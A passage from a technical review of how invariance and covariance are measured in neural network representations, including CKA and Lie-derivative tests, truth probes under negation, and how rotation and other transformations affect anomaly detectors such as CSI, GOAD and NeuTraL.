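A value of 0 means exact invariance. If the four quarter turns of a picture have the representations (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), their average is (0, 0), and each lies at distance 1 from it. Dividing this distance by the typical distance between the representations of different images gives the picture's contribution, which is 0.1 if the typical distance is 10 and 0.5 if it is 2. Without the division, the measure would depend on the representation's arbitrary scale. Doubling every number in the representation and halving the weights applied to it would double the score but leave the network's output unchanged.

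For a classifier's final class probabilities, the measure uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the distance and omits D. To measure covariance in convolutional layers, Kvinge and colleagues assumed a g′ that rotates each channel's map by the same angle as the image, then took the cosine similarity between the rotated map and the map computed from the rotated image. In networks with built-in covariance, rotating the image also moves maps from one channel to another, so they matched the channels accordingly. In ordinary networks, they assumed that every channel keeps its place.

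The method requires the transformations to form a known group. This excludes changes of background, as well as changes of scale, which can lose information and so have no exact inverse. In hidden layers, the method also requires a known g′, which nobody has for changes of colour.

### Very small transformations

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measure what happens at the very start of a transformation. For rotation, turn the image by a tiny angle t, encode it, and apply the inverse of g′ to the result. The Lie derivative is the rate at which the outcome changes as t moves away from zero:

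Lf(x) = d/dt [ g′ₜ⁻¹ f(gₜx) ] at t = 0.

If f is covariant, the expression in brackets always equals f(x), so the derivative is zero. The "local equivariance error" is the average of ‖Lf(x)‖² over images, divided by the number of outputs. The same derivative tests for invariance when g′ does nothing. For example, as the point (3, 4) rotates counterclockwise about the origin, its distance from the origin has a derivative of 0. Its first coordinate has a derivative of −4 per radian, so a turn of one degree lowers it by about 0.07.

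Usefully, the chain rule splits the derivative into contributions from the individual layers. In Gruver and colleagues' analysis, much of the error came from aliasing. A grid too coarse for a fine pattern records a coarser pattern instead, and when the image shifts, this false pattern moves by the wrong distance or in the wrong direction. Reducing a layer's resolution causes aliasing, as do the non-linear functions between layers, which create new fine patterns. A convolutional network can therefore respond erratically to a shift of half a pixel.

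They then tested 410 image classifiers. The more accurate ones had smaller errors for shifts, rotations and shears. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks had no smaller errors than vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and have far less covariance built in. Larger models, more data and better training methods reduced the error more than a special anti-aliasing layer did.

### Tests that do without an induced action

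The derivative is reliable only if the assumed g′ is correct. In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) compared the derivative with their own test, based on centred kernel alignment (CKA), on four networks that process sets of points in the plane. One of the networks is exactly covariant to rotation by design. In both columns, a lower value should mean a more covariant network.

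| Network | Lie-derivative error | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly covariant by design | 0.9999 | 0.0000 |
| Ordinary, trained with augmentation | 0.3702 | 0.0087 |
| Ordinary, trained without augmentation | 0.6413 | 0.0425 |
| Ordinary, untrained | 0.2518 | 0.4601 |

The derivative ranked the exactly covariant network last because the assumed g′ was wrong for it. It ranked the untrained network first because that network's output was over 700 times less sensitive to the input than the outputs of the other networks. Having to assume g′ is a problem particularly in hidden layers. At the output of a classifier, the right g′ is known because the class scores should stay the same, so the comparison of the 410 classifiers does not depend on a guess.

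CKA compares how a set of images is arranged before and after the transformation. Encode n images, subtract the mean, and make a table K of the inner products between all pairs of representations. Make a second table K′ for the transformed images. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long vectors:

CKA = ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖).

If g′ rotates or reflects the space of representations, it changes no inner product, so CKA is 1. A value below 1 therefore rules out exact covariance with a g′ of this kind. An invariant representation that distinguishes the images also scores 1, so a score of 1 does not prove covariance in the narrower sense. A g′ that stretches some directions more than others lowers the score even if covariance is exact.

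Schlesinger and colleagues also examined a looser test based on mutual information, which checks only whether the representations before and after the transformation determine each other. They ran all 65,536 black-and-white images of 4 × 4 pixels through a filter that detects edges in one direction. Giving the image a half turn rotates the filter's output and reverses its sign. The test gave a perfect score of 1 without any information about the sign change, while a test that checks only for rotation would have given the wrong result. The score was 0.195 for a quarter turn, to which the filter is not covariant. But like the bare definition, this test accepts any lossless scrambling, such as the compressed image file. If every image has its own code, even randomly shuffled pairs get a perfect score.

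None of these scores separates covariance from invariance. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, score each property separately for layers whose features form a grid. They look for weighted combinations of grid positions in the original that correlate with combinations in the transformed copy. The average correlation is the covariance score. The invariance score is high only if the matching combinations also use the same positions. When they artificially shifted, scaled or turned feature maps, the covariance score stayed above 0.85 and the invariance score fell sharply. An untransformed copy scored close to 1 on both, so one has to read the two scores together. Schlesinger and colleagues found that the covariance score wrongly drops for networks in which a rotation mixes the channels.

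### Predicting the transformation from the representation

Another common test is to train a small model to predict the transformation's parameters, such as the angle of a rotation, and measure its error on new images. The model receives f(x) and f(gx), or only f(gx) if the objects have a usual orientation. If the model does better than chance, the representation is not invariant.

A model may be able to predict the angle of rotation from a representation that isn't covariant, because one coordinate could hold the angle while all the others change erratically. An exactly covariant representation can also fail to identify the angle. When the input rotates, the representation (x² − y², 2xy) rotates by twice the angle, so no model can use it to tell a turn of 30 degrees from one of 210.

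Lenc and Vedaldi used their fitted maps to estimate the angle of cat faces. They applied the map for each candidate angle, in steps of 10 degrees, to the features, scored the results with a linear model, and chose the angle with the highest score. On randomly rotated faces, always guessing the same angle gave an average error of 87 degrees. The fitted maps reduced this to 17 degrees with features from AlexNet's fifth layer, while rotating the image and encoding it again for every candidate gave 13 degrees. Even a late layer of a network trained only to recognise objects therefore kept much of the information about the angle. With the histogram of oriented gradients, the two methods were almost equally accurate (19.1 and 18.9 degrees), and the fitted maps were 22 times faster.

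### Does augmentation produce covariant layers?

Networks with built-in symmetry become invariant in stages, with covariant layers followed by a step that discards the angle. A network trained on rotated copies might do the same. Kvinge and colleagues tested this in 2022. They trained ten ordinary convolutional networks and ten with built-in covariance to 45-degree rotations on randomly rotated images of the handwritten digits 0 to 8. All twenty networks exceeded 98% accuracy. The researchers then computed the measures for all eight angles on 50 randomly chosen test images.

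During training, the ordinary networks became more invariant in their last hidden representation and in their class probabilities. Their layers became slightly more covariant at the start, then stopped improving. The networks with built-in symmetry had far more covariant layers, but their advantage in final invariance was much smaller. Kvinge and colleagues conclude that augmentation produces invariance by some means other than layer covariance, apparently in the final layers.

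This conclusion depends on the assumed g′, which rotates each feature map but keeps it in the same channel. An ordinary network might instead learn rotated copies of its filters, like those Cohen and Welling built into their networks. The researchers searched the filters of AlexNet networks for such copies and found no sign that augmentation creates them, but they call this check preliminary.

Two studies from 2026 found that augmentation raises covariance scores. Lin and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with and without small random rotations, shifts and changes of scale. Augmentation raised the covariance score in the deeper layers from 0.45 to about 0.62, and the invariance score in the deepest layer from 0.28 to 0.41. Schlesinger and colleagues trained several types of network on six kinds of task, including image recognition and the prediction of fluid flow. On most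 tasks, augmentation brought the CKA of the last layer closer to 1. Adding colour to images was an exception, probably because that task depends more on texture than on position.

These results do not refute the earlier one. Both scores also rise when a representation becomes more invariant, and Lin and colleagues used rotations of at most 15 degrees, while the 2022 study used multiples of 45 degrees. There is good evidence that augmentation makes the final representation more invariant, but it is still unclear whether augmentation also creates covariant layers earlier in the network.

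The choice of distance can change which networks rank as more invariant. When Kvinge and colleagues replaced the ordinary distance with cosine similarity, networks without built-in symmetry scored as more invariant than networks with it. The networks with built-in symmetry kept rotated versions of an image closer together, but the others spread different images further apart, and the measure is a ratio of these two quantities. A detector that compares an input with its nearest familiar neighbours depends on both, so it is useful to know them separately.

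A smaller experiment compared four trained networks of the ResNet family on mirrored photographs. SimCLR, whose contrastive training uses mirrored copies as positives, was the most invariant. DINO, which also learns without labels but has no contrastive loss, was not clearly more invariant than the two networks trained with labels, so training without labels does not seem to produce invariance by itself.

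### Unfamiliar data and untrained networks

Invariance learned from one kind of image may not hold for another. Kvinge and colleagues trained networks on ordinary handwritten digits, then measured their invariance on noisy, blurred and inverted digits, characters from other scripts, and greyscale photographs. On these images, the last hidden representation of networks trained with rotated copies was clearly more invariant than that of untrained networks, and not much less invariant than that of networks with built-in symmetry. The researchers describe the transfer as mild and consider built-in symmetry the safer choice when invariance is critical.

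The order was different for the class probabilities, where the untrained networks were by far the most invariant, followed by those with built-in symmetry and then those trained with augmentation. An untrained network gives almost the same probabilities for any input, so rotating the input barely changes them. The measure for hidden representations corrects for this by dividing by the distance between different images, but the measure for class probabilities does not. An untrained network is therefore a useful control for any test of invariance.

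Gruver and colleagues found that their classifiers were less covariant on new photographs than on training photographs, and less covariant still on medical images of tissue and retinas. The drop was similar for convolutional networks and transformers. Some detectors treat a failure of covariance as a sign that an input is unfamiliar.

A network designed to separate an object's angle from its other properties may keep its invariance better. In *Domain Generalization in Robust Invariant Representation*, Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2023) trained one on the rotated digits 0 to 4. They then tested whether the similarity of two representations showed that one image was a rotated copy of the other. The network performed well on the digits 5 to 9, and a version trained on digits also did well on pictures of clothing. The task was fairly easy because the non-matching pairs always came from different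 classes.

### Vision models in 2026

In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) tested four widely used image encoders: CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and the visual part of Qwen2.5-VL. They computed the cosine similarity between each encoder's representations of a written character and a rotated copy. The similarity stayed high for rotations up to about 30 degrees and fell at larger angles, most steeply for DINOv2, so none of the encoders is fully invariant to rotation. The test does not show whether they are covariant, because it involves no prediction of how the representation should change.

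The same study gave complete vision-language models two pictures and asked whether turning the first could produce the second. Half of the pairs matched, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.2 answered correctly for 99.5% of photographs, 92.3% of sketches and 75.6% of handwritten characters from 50 scripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92.7%, 86.5% and 76.9% on the same three sets. Most errors were missed rotations. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised only 55% of the matching character pairs, but correctly rejected 99% of the pairs with different characters. Some smaller open models answered "no" to almost every pair.

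Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on recognising the object and handle its geometry poorly. The comparison is not exact, because the photographs and sketches were turned by multiples of 90 degrees and the characters by 10 to 90 degrees. The answers also depend on more than the encoder. The models did better when asked whether the two pictures show the same object, so a wrong answer does not prove that the representation no longer contains the angle. Both companies have since released stronger models.

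### Tests for too much invariance

All the measures so far start with a transformation that someone has chosen, so they cannot show whether the network also ignores changes that matter. To find such changes, researchers can start with the representation of one input and search for a very different input that produces the same representation.

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues measured invariance with a classifier that can run backwards. Its output consists of the class scores and a remainder that holds everything else about the image. They combined the class scores of one image with the remainder of another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second but had exactly the class scores of the first. They could change the content of almost any image this way without affecting the class scores, even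 though the remainder still held the information about that content.

Training a network to be robust can make it more likely to ignore changes it should register. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers trained, or even proven, to give the same answer whenever the pixels change by less than a set amount. Some changes within that limit made human judges see a different handwritten digit. The classifiers still gave their original answer, as intended, and so misclassified the changed images.

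Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the search to many networks for images and sounds. Metamers are physically different stimuli that a system cannot tell apart. To make them, the team started from noise and adjusted it until a chosen layer responded almost as it did to a natural image or sound. People often could not recognise the metamers made by matching a late layer. Other networks often failed to recognise them too, so many of these invariances are specific to a single network.

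A detector cannot flag noise that has the same representation as a familiar photograph. A network with a low G-EED can still give noise such a representation, because G-EED only measures how the network responds to transformations in the chosen group.

### Why a measurement does not establish a cause

Accuracy and covariance were correlated across Gruver and colleagues' 410 classifiers, but the more accurate models also tended to be larger or to have more data or better training, any of which could improve both accuracy and covariance. One improved training method substantially reduced the covariance error, even though its techniques, such as blending pairs of photographs, have no obvious connection with covariance.

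The pattern also has exceptions. Untrained networks can have the most invariant class probabilities and still be useless. Kvinge and colleagues trained networks to classify ships seen from above, a task where orientation should not matter. The networks that started from ImageNet weights were less invariant to rotation than those trained from scratch, but tended to be slightly more accurate.

Testing whether covariance improves performance requires changing it while keeping the architecture, the data and the rest of the training the same. The effect may still differ from layer to layer, since forcing covariance on late layers can reduce accuracy.

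### Truth and negation in language models

The same distinction applies to text. Researchers train simple classifiers, called probes, to read from a language model's internal activations whether a statement is true. The probe's output should stay the same when someone rephrases the statement and flip when someone negates it. It should be invariant to paraphrase and covariant to negation, with a change of sign as g′. Probes trained only on affirmative statements often fail on negated ones, and Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, explain why. They found that the activations for a given topic are roughly

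a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P,

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vectors t_G and t_P are two directions in the space of activations. Negating a statement reverses both τ and p. The t_G part therefore changes sign, as it should, but the t_P part stays the same because the two changes cancel. On affirmative statements p is always +1, so a probe cannot tell the two parts apart and learns a mixture of them. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular and both have length 1, a probe along t_G + t_P gives μ's contribution plus or minus 2 for affirmative statements. For negated statements the two parts cancel, so it cannot distinguish true from false. Training on both kinds of statement isolates t_G, and the resulting classifier distinguished true from false statements with 94% accuracy.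 Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that not all language models have such a consistent direction for truth, and that more capable models represent it more consistently, especially under negation.

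## Training experiments: should a detector ignore a transformation or register it?

The most direct way to find out whether a detector needs invariance or covariance is to train the same network both ways and compare. Before anyone did this for rotation, researchers had built detectors by training networks to identify the transformation applied to an image, a task that an invariant network cannot perform.

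### Detection by naming the transformation

Golan and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, trained a network on images of a single class, such as dogs. They made 72 versions of each image by combining rotations of 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees with optional mirroring and nine shifts, and the network learned to identify the combination. To score a new image, they made the same 72 versions and measured how well the network identified them. They expected a network trained on dogs to do worse on ships.

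A simple form of the score is the average probability the network gives to the correct answer. Suppose there are only the four rotations, and the probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8 for a new picture of a dog and 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4 for a picture of a ship. The averages are 0.85 and 0.4, so the ship counts as less familiar.

The usual test is one-class CIFAR-10. Researchers train a detector on one of the ten classes, treat the other nine as unfamiliar, repeat this for every class and average the AUROC. Golan and El-Yaniv's method reached 86.0%, compared with 64.8% for the best earlier method they tested. *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2019) reports 83.3% with the four rotations alone and 90.1% after adding shifts. A clustering method that trains networks to be invariant to rotation and other geometric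 changes reached only 67.4% in that paper's comparison, but invariance is not the only way it differs from the other methods.

### Why familiar images need a usual orientation

The method fails if the familiar images look the same after the transformation. Golan and El-Yaniv showed this with handwritten digits and networks that only had to tell two versions of each image apart. When the familiar digit was 8 and the two versions were the original and its mirror image, the AUROC for detecting 3s was 64.6%, because a mirrored 8 still looks like an 8. When 3 was the familiar digit and the network had to detect 8s, the AUROC rose to 95.7%. Keeping 8 as the familiar digit but shifting the images by seven pixels instead of mirroring them gave 91.9%.

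For rotations, a short calculation explains the condition. Let p(x) be the probability density of familiar images, and write R₉₀x for the image x turned by 90 degrees. Suppose the four rotations are equally likely in training. By Bayes' rule, a perfect classifier gives the correct rotation the probability

p(x) / [p(x) + p(R₉₀x) + p(R₁₈₀x) + p(R₂₇₀x)],

whichever of the four rotations it has to name. If familiar images are equally common in all four orientations, this is 1/4 for every image, and the network can only guess. If the upright version is 97 times as likely as each of the others, it is 0.97.

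The formula compares an image only with its own rotated versions, so an unfamiliar image could be a million times less likely than a familiar one in all four orientations and still score 0.97. Even a perfect classifier could therefore miss it. Detection works because real networks tend to become less accurate on unfamiliar objects, but their training does not guarantee this.

Bergman and Hoshen (2020), in *Classification-Based Anomaly Detection for General Data*, tried to correct this weakness with a method called GOAD. For each transformation, they averaged the representations of the transformed training images to get a centre, and made the transformation's probability depend on the squared distance to that centre. But a point far from every centre can still be slightly closer to one. If its squared distances to two centres were 100 and 103, distance alone would give the nearer one a probability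 of 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 95%. They therefore added a small constant to each transformation's score, which makes the probabilities nearly equal for distant points. GOAD reached 88.2% on one-class CIFAR-10 with the same transformations as Golan and El-Yaniv.

For rotation prediction to help detect unfamiliar images, only the familiar images need a usual orientation. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a classifier on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, added rotation prediction as a second task, and included the rotation error in the detection score. The average AUROC over eight kinds of unfamiliar image rose from 91.4% to 96.2%. The largest gain, from 87.9% to 97.4%, was for textures. Textures often look much the same at any rotation, so the network probably could not predict their rotation, which made them easy to detect.

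These figures come from different networks. When Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) reran the methods with an 18-layer ResNet in *CSI*, predicting the four rotations reached 88.4% instead of 83.3%, while GOAD fell to 85.1%, reversing the order of the two methods. Differences of a few points between papers are therefore weak evidence about the methods.

### The same network trained both ways

CSI ("contrasting shifted instances") is a training method for detectors. Tack and colleagues started from SimCLR, whose positives are cropped, mirrored, recoloured and grey copies of the same photograph. They then tested one further transformation at a time in two ways, using the same 18-layer ResNet and data. One version of the training pulled the transformed copies towards the original as additional positives, and the other pushed them away as negatives.

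When the transformation is rotation, the second version starts with 128 photographs and turns each by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which gives 512 pictures. Making two randomly cropped and recoloured copies of each picture gives 1,024 copies. For any one copy, called the anchor, the only positive is the other copy of the same photograph in the same orientation. The remaining 1,022 are negatives, and six of them show the same photograph in a different orientation. The network has to keep these six apart from the anchor while still ignoring cropping and colour.

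Tack and colleagues also added a linear classifier that predicts the rotation, as in the earlier detectors. The total loss is the equally weighted sum of the contrastive loss and the classifier's loss.

Their basic score for a new image x uses its representation z(x) and those of the training images xₘ:

s(x) = maxₘ cos(z(xₘ), z(x)) × ‖z(x)‖.

The score multiplies the cosine similarity to the most similar training image by the length of the representation, and a high score means that the image is familiar. An image with a similarity of 0.9 and a length of 20 scores 18, while one with 0.8 and 10 scores 8. It is surprising that the length is useful, since the contrastive loss depends only on directions. But in experiments by Tack and colleagues, familiar images developed longer representations during training. They suspect that lengthening the vectors is an easy way for the network to bring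 the directions of two copies closer together.

To compute its full score, CSI applies each of the four rotations to the new image and compares each version with training images rotated the same way. It then adds the rotation classifier's outputs for the correct rotations and averages the result over random crops and recolourings.

The table gives the average AUROC on one-class CIFAR-10 for six transformations. Without any of them, the contrastive baseline reached 87.9%.

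| Added transformation | Pulled together | Pushed apart and classified |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by quarter turns | 76.5 | 94.3 |
| Shuffling the parts of the image | 73.1 | 90.7 |
| Random noise | 85.5 | 89.3 |
| Blur | 88.0 | 89.2 |
| Blanking out a patch | 84.3 | 88.5 |
| Edge filter | 85.0 | 88.3 |

Pulling rotated copies together lowered the score by 11.4 points, while pushing them apart raised it by 6.4. For all six transformations, treating the transformed copies as negatives worked better than treating them as positives, although the difference for blur was small.

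These experiments don't support registering every transformation. The baseline already pulls crops and recoloured copies together, and when Tack and colleagues stopped using crops, the AUROC fell from 87.9% to 55.7%, close to chance. Without the colour changes it was 78.8%, and without the conversion to grey it was 78.4%. Using grey copies as negatives gave 88.3%, almost the same as using them as positives. For conversion to grey, including the copies mattered far more than whether the network learned to ignore or register the change.

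Roughly half of rotation's improvement over the baseline came from the more elaborate scoring rather than the representation. With a network trained on the full loss, the basic score reached 91.3% and the full score 94.3%. The full score also takes a lot of computation, because each test image has to pass through the network 160 times.

Linear evaluation accuracy on the ten CIFAR-10 classes was nearly the same for the two representations, at 90.48% with SimCLR and 90.19% with CSI. Anyone choosing between the networks by this common measure would have had no reason to prefer CSI, although it was much better at detection.

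CSI also did better on a harder set of 30 ImageNet classes, reaching 91.6% compared with 85.7% for Hendrycks and colleagues' best methods. But some pairs of classes remained difficult. A CSI network trained on cats detected dogs with an AUROC of only 67.0%, and one trained on deer detected horses with 69.0%.

Tack and colleagues also found that faulty resizing had left artificial noise in the unfamiliar images of two popular test sets. As a result, a score based only on differences between neighbouring pixels, with no neural network, detected one of the sets with an AUROC of 95.7%. On a correctly resized replacement, its AUROC fell to 44.1%, while CSI's fell only from 97.5% to 90.3%. CSI's advantage therefore does not depend on this fault, but older results on the original sets may be too favourable.

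### Textures reverse the result

Photographs of animals and vehicles usually have a clear upright orientation. Tack and colleagues repeated the experiment with images that do not, using varied textures as the familiar images and textiles as the unfamiliar ones. The SimCLR baseline reached 70.3%. Pushing rotated copies apart reduced this to 65.9%, while pushing noisy copies apart raised it to 80.1%.

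The orientation condition predicts this. If the rotated textures are as typical of the data as the originals, training on rotation teaches the network to separate typical images from other typical images. Noise, however, makes a texture look unusual, so separating noisy copies from clean ones is closer to the detector's task.

The experiment used only one pair of datasets, and Tack and colleagues did not report a version that trained the network to give rotated copies of a texture similar representations. It is therefore evidence that registering rotation can do harm, but it does not settle whether training for invariance would work better than leaving rotation out. The question matters in practice because steel surfaces, fabrics and aerial photographs often lack a usual orientation too. In the reviews of *CSI* (2020) published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, one referee accepted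 that rotation might work for carefully selected collections such as CIFAR-10 but doubted that it would "suffice for real datasets".

### A rule for choosing the transformation

Tack and colleagues propose choosing a shifting transformation before training the final detector. They first train an ordinary SimCLR network on the familiar images. Then they treat transformed copies of those images as unfamiliar and measure how well the network's score separates them from the originals. They call the resulting AUROC the transformation's "OOD-ness". The best candidate has a high OOD-ness but still produces meaningful images.

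On CIFAR-10, OOD-ness was 85.2% for rotation, 83.8% for shuffling, 79.5% for blanking out a patch, 76.0% for blur, 74.4% for noise and 69.2% for the edge filter. Rotation and shuffling were also the two most useful shifting transformations, and the edge filter was the least useful. Blanking out a patch fits less well, because it ranked third in OOD-ness but fifth as a shifting transformation. On textures, the rule correctly ranked noise (75.7%) above rotation (50.6%, almost exactly chance).

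The rule requires no examples of real anomalies, but someone must judge whether the images stay meaningful, because a transformation that replaced every photograph with static could have a very high OOD-ness without teaching the network anything about objects. A poster on *CSI* lists which transformations to contrast as an open question. Combining transformations helped little in the original experiments, where adding noise, blur or shuffling to rotation raised the AUROC from 94.3% to between 94.6% and 94.7%.

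### Does covariance explain the gain?

The experiment shows that a detector of CIFAR-10 classes benefits from being sensitive to rotation. It does not show that covariance is better than invariance, because using rotated copies as negatives enforces only sensitivity.

Suppose the network can represent each picture as one of four directions: north, east, south or west. As one cat turns in steps of 90 degrees, its representation could move from north to east, then south, then west. Another cat's could move from north to west, then east, then south. In both cases, the four versions are well apart, as the contrastive loss requires. But a quarter turn takes the first cat from north to east and the second from north to west, so no single map on directions describes both changes.

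If the rotation classifier identifies every rotation correctly, turning a picture by 90 degrees moves the highest of its four outputs to the next position. The outputs are then roughly covariant, and g′ cycles them. If this predictability were the main cause of the improvement, one might expect the classifier to contribute most of it. Used alone, however, the classifier reached 88.6%, less than a point above the baseline, while the contrastive part alone reached 91.6%. Together they reached 94.3%, so the classifier does add something. Each version also used its own detection score, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the representation.

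The results for noise, blur and blanked-out patches are also hard to explain by covariance. Pushing apart copies altered in these ways improved detection. But noise is random, so one image can have many noisy copies, and no fixed g′ can predict the representation of each one. Blur and blanking out a patch destroy information that g′ might need.

A more basic difficulty is that the unfamiliar images in one-class CIFAR-10 aren't rotated. The detector has to tell upright ships from upright dogs, so knowing the angle gives it little direct help. The likelihood-ratio argument implies that a representation that discarded only the angle should lose little on this task. The loss of 11.4 points therefore suggests that training for invariance also removed other useful information, or arranged it in a way that the score could not use. The network may have lost features such as sky above and ground below,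 but the experiments do not test this.

Tack and colleagues suggest instead that rotated copies serve as artificial outliers. A detector normally trains only on familiar images, so it has no examples of outliers. A picture of an upside-down dog has the same colours and textures as an upright one but is not typical, so learning to separate the two may teach the network where the familiar images end. This explanation fits the success of the OOD-ness rule and the reversal on textures, and it also applies to noise.

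Training on genuine outliers can help or hurt detection, depending on how the training uses them. When Tack and colleagues used unrelated photographs as extra negatives, detection got worse. They attribute this to the contrastive loss, which also makes the network separate the unrelated photographs from one another, an unnecessary task. In Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments, adding unrelated photographs raised the AUROC from 90.1% to 95.6%. For those photographs, the network only had to assign equal probabilities to the possible transformations.

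Another NeurIPS referee complained that the paper did not clearly explain why the shifted copies help. Tack and colleagues did not measure covariance error. A better test of covariance would measure both covariance error and AUROC for two networks that are equally sensitive to rotation, when only one network's representation changes predictably.

### Good detection without shifted copies

In *No Shifted Augmentations (NSA)* (2023), Yousef, Ackermann and colleagues proposed a third explanation, that detection depends on how compactly the familiar images lie in the space of representations. They trained SimCLR on single CIFAR-10 classes for much longer than usual. Detection peaked within a few hundred passes through the data and then declined considerably. Linear evaluation stayed almost constant, so the features remained good, but they spread more and more evenly over the sphere of possible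 directions.

A circle illustrates why this does harm. If 1,000 familiar images are evenly spaced around it, every point is within 0.18 degrees of a familiar image, so every unfamiliar image looks familiar. If the same 1,000 images cover an arc of only 36 degrees, nine out of ten random points on the circle lie outside that arc.

Contrastive learning spreads images out because it pushes different photographs apart. Shifted copies may counteract this, since the upright images have to leave room for the rotated ones. Yousef and colleagues tried to keep the familiar images compact without such copies. They divided each representation by its length before passing it to the last layers used in training, so that the network could not reduce its loss by changing the length. They also used SimSiam, which pulls copies of the same photograph together but has no negatives to push apart.

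They tested the networks in two conditions. In one, all the training images belonged to the familiar class. In the other, 10% came from other classes but weren't marked as such, as may happen when nobody has checked the data. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | Rotated copies as negatives | Clean data | 10% polluted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | no | 86.3 | 65.6 |
| SimCLR, normalised | no | 88.9 | 79.8 |
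| SimCLR | yes | 90.7 | 79.6 |
| SimCLR, normalised | yes | 92.9 | 83.9 |
| SimSiam, normalised | no | 91.7 | 86.3 |

On clean data, SimSiam with normalisation came within about a point of the best version with rotated copies. A detector therefore does not need training on rotation to do well. But within SimCLR, rotated copies still add about four points after normalisation. Compactness may explain part of their effect, but normalisation does not replace them.

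With polluted data, SimSiam did better than every version of SimCLR on CIFAR-10, but not on the other datasets. On polluted CIFAR-100, normalised SimCLR with rotated copies reached 82.8% and normalised SimSiam 80.3%. On pictures of clothing, the figures were 80.9% and 75.3%. The case for avoiding shifted copies is stronger when the familiar images have no usual orientation, because a method that avoids such copies does not need one.

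None of this is evidence for invariance to rotation, because Yousef and colleagues' version without shifted copies leaves rotation out of training. The network learns to ignore other changes, such as cropping, but it learns neither to ignore rotation nor to register it.

Detectors that start from large pretrained networks have since beaten all these results on CIFAR-10, but pretraining does not always help. On photographs of house numbers, Yousef and colleagues reached 94.9% by training from scratch, while the pretrained networks they tried reached 61% to 70%.

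### Learned transformations for time series and tables

Rotation has no obvious counterpart in a heart recording or a table of medical measurements. For tables, Bergman and Hoshen used random affine transformations, which multiply the list of measurements by a random matrix and add a random vector. *Neural Transformation Learning for Deep Anomaly Detection Beyond Images* (Qiu, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2021) describes NeuTraL, a method that learns the transformations instead. It trains several small networks that transform the input, together with an encoder that represents the results.

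Let x₁, …, x_K be the transformed versions of an input x, and let h(a, b) = exp s(a, b), where s is the scaled cosine similarity from contrastive learning. The score, which is also the training loss, is

S(x) = −Σₖ log [ h(xₖ, x) / (h(xₖ, x) + Σ_{l≠k} h(xₖ, x_l)) ].

The score is low when each transformed version of an input resembles the original but differs from the other versions. Training makes the score low for familiar inputs, so a high score indicates an unfamiliar one. Suppose there are two transformations, and the similarity h is e² between each version and the original and 1 between the two versions. Each term is then −log[e²/(e² + 1)] ≈ 0.13, for a total of about 0.25. If all three representations are identical, each term is log 2 ≈ 0.69 and the total is about 1.39.

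An encoder that is invariant to all K transformations gives every input the same anomaly score, K log K, so it cannot distinguish anomalies from normal inputs. NeuTraL therefore has to register which transformation it has applied while preserving what the transformed versions share with the original.

Ordinary losses do not work for learning transformations because they have trivial solutions. If the task is to identify the transformation, each small network can output its own fixed signal and ignore the input. If the task is to give two versions of an input similar representations, the small networks can leave the input unchanged. Qiu and colleagues prove that neither solution minimises their loss, because a fixed signal does not resemble the original input and unchanged copies do not differ from one another.

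They tested NeuTraL on five sets of time series, again with one familiar class at a time, and compared its learned transformations with ones they had designed by hand. On recordings of people walking, running, sawing or imitating a seizure, the learned transformations scored 92.6%, the hand-designed ones 80.4% and the best competing method 85.8%. On arm signals used to direct aircraft, the learned transformations scored 94.5% and the hand-designed ones 78.4%. The hand-designed transformations scored higher only on smartwatch recordings of badminton and squash, by 87.7% to 86.5%.

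The results were less favourable to NeuTraL when all classes but one were familiar. On spoken digits, it reached 85.1%, while a simple method that compares the density of data around an input with the density around its neighbours reached 93.1%. The simple method also scored higher on recordings of pen movements, by 90.3% to 87.4%. Learned transformations seem to be most useful when the familiar data are fairly uniform.

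On spoken digits, some of the transformations NeuTraL learned blanked out whole bands of frequencies, and no inverse can restore the lost information. Unlike rotations, the learned transformations therefore don't form a group, so NeuTraL's success is better evidence for sensitivity to well-chosen changes than for covariance in the strict sense.

For tables, Qiu and colleagues report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the proportion of flagged inputs that are anomalies and the proportion of anomalies that are flagged. On a small set of thyroid measurements, NeuTraL scored 76.8% and GOAD 74.5%. A difference this small deserves little weight because the results depend heavily on the settings. *Beyond Individual Input for Deep Anomaly Detection on Tabular Data* (2023) compares three configurations of GOAD on the thyroid data. The configuration designed for this dataset scored 72.5%, and two designed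 for detecting computer intrusions scored 17.2% and 32.9%. Someone with only familiar examples has no labelled anomalies with which to choose between such settings. *Self-supervise, Refine, Repeat* (2021) found that an ordinary classifier of the transformations performs about as well on tables as GOAD's distances, or slightly worse.

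## Detecting unfamiliar inputs by checking whether covariance holds

A network that learns covariance from examples has to satisfy f(gx) = g′f(x) only on those examples. The equation may fail on inputs unlike them, so a detector can use the covariance error to measure unfamiliarity.

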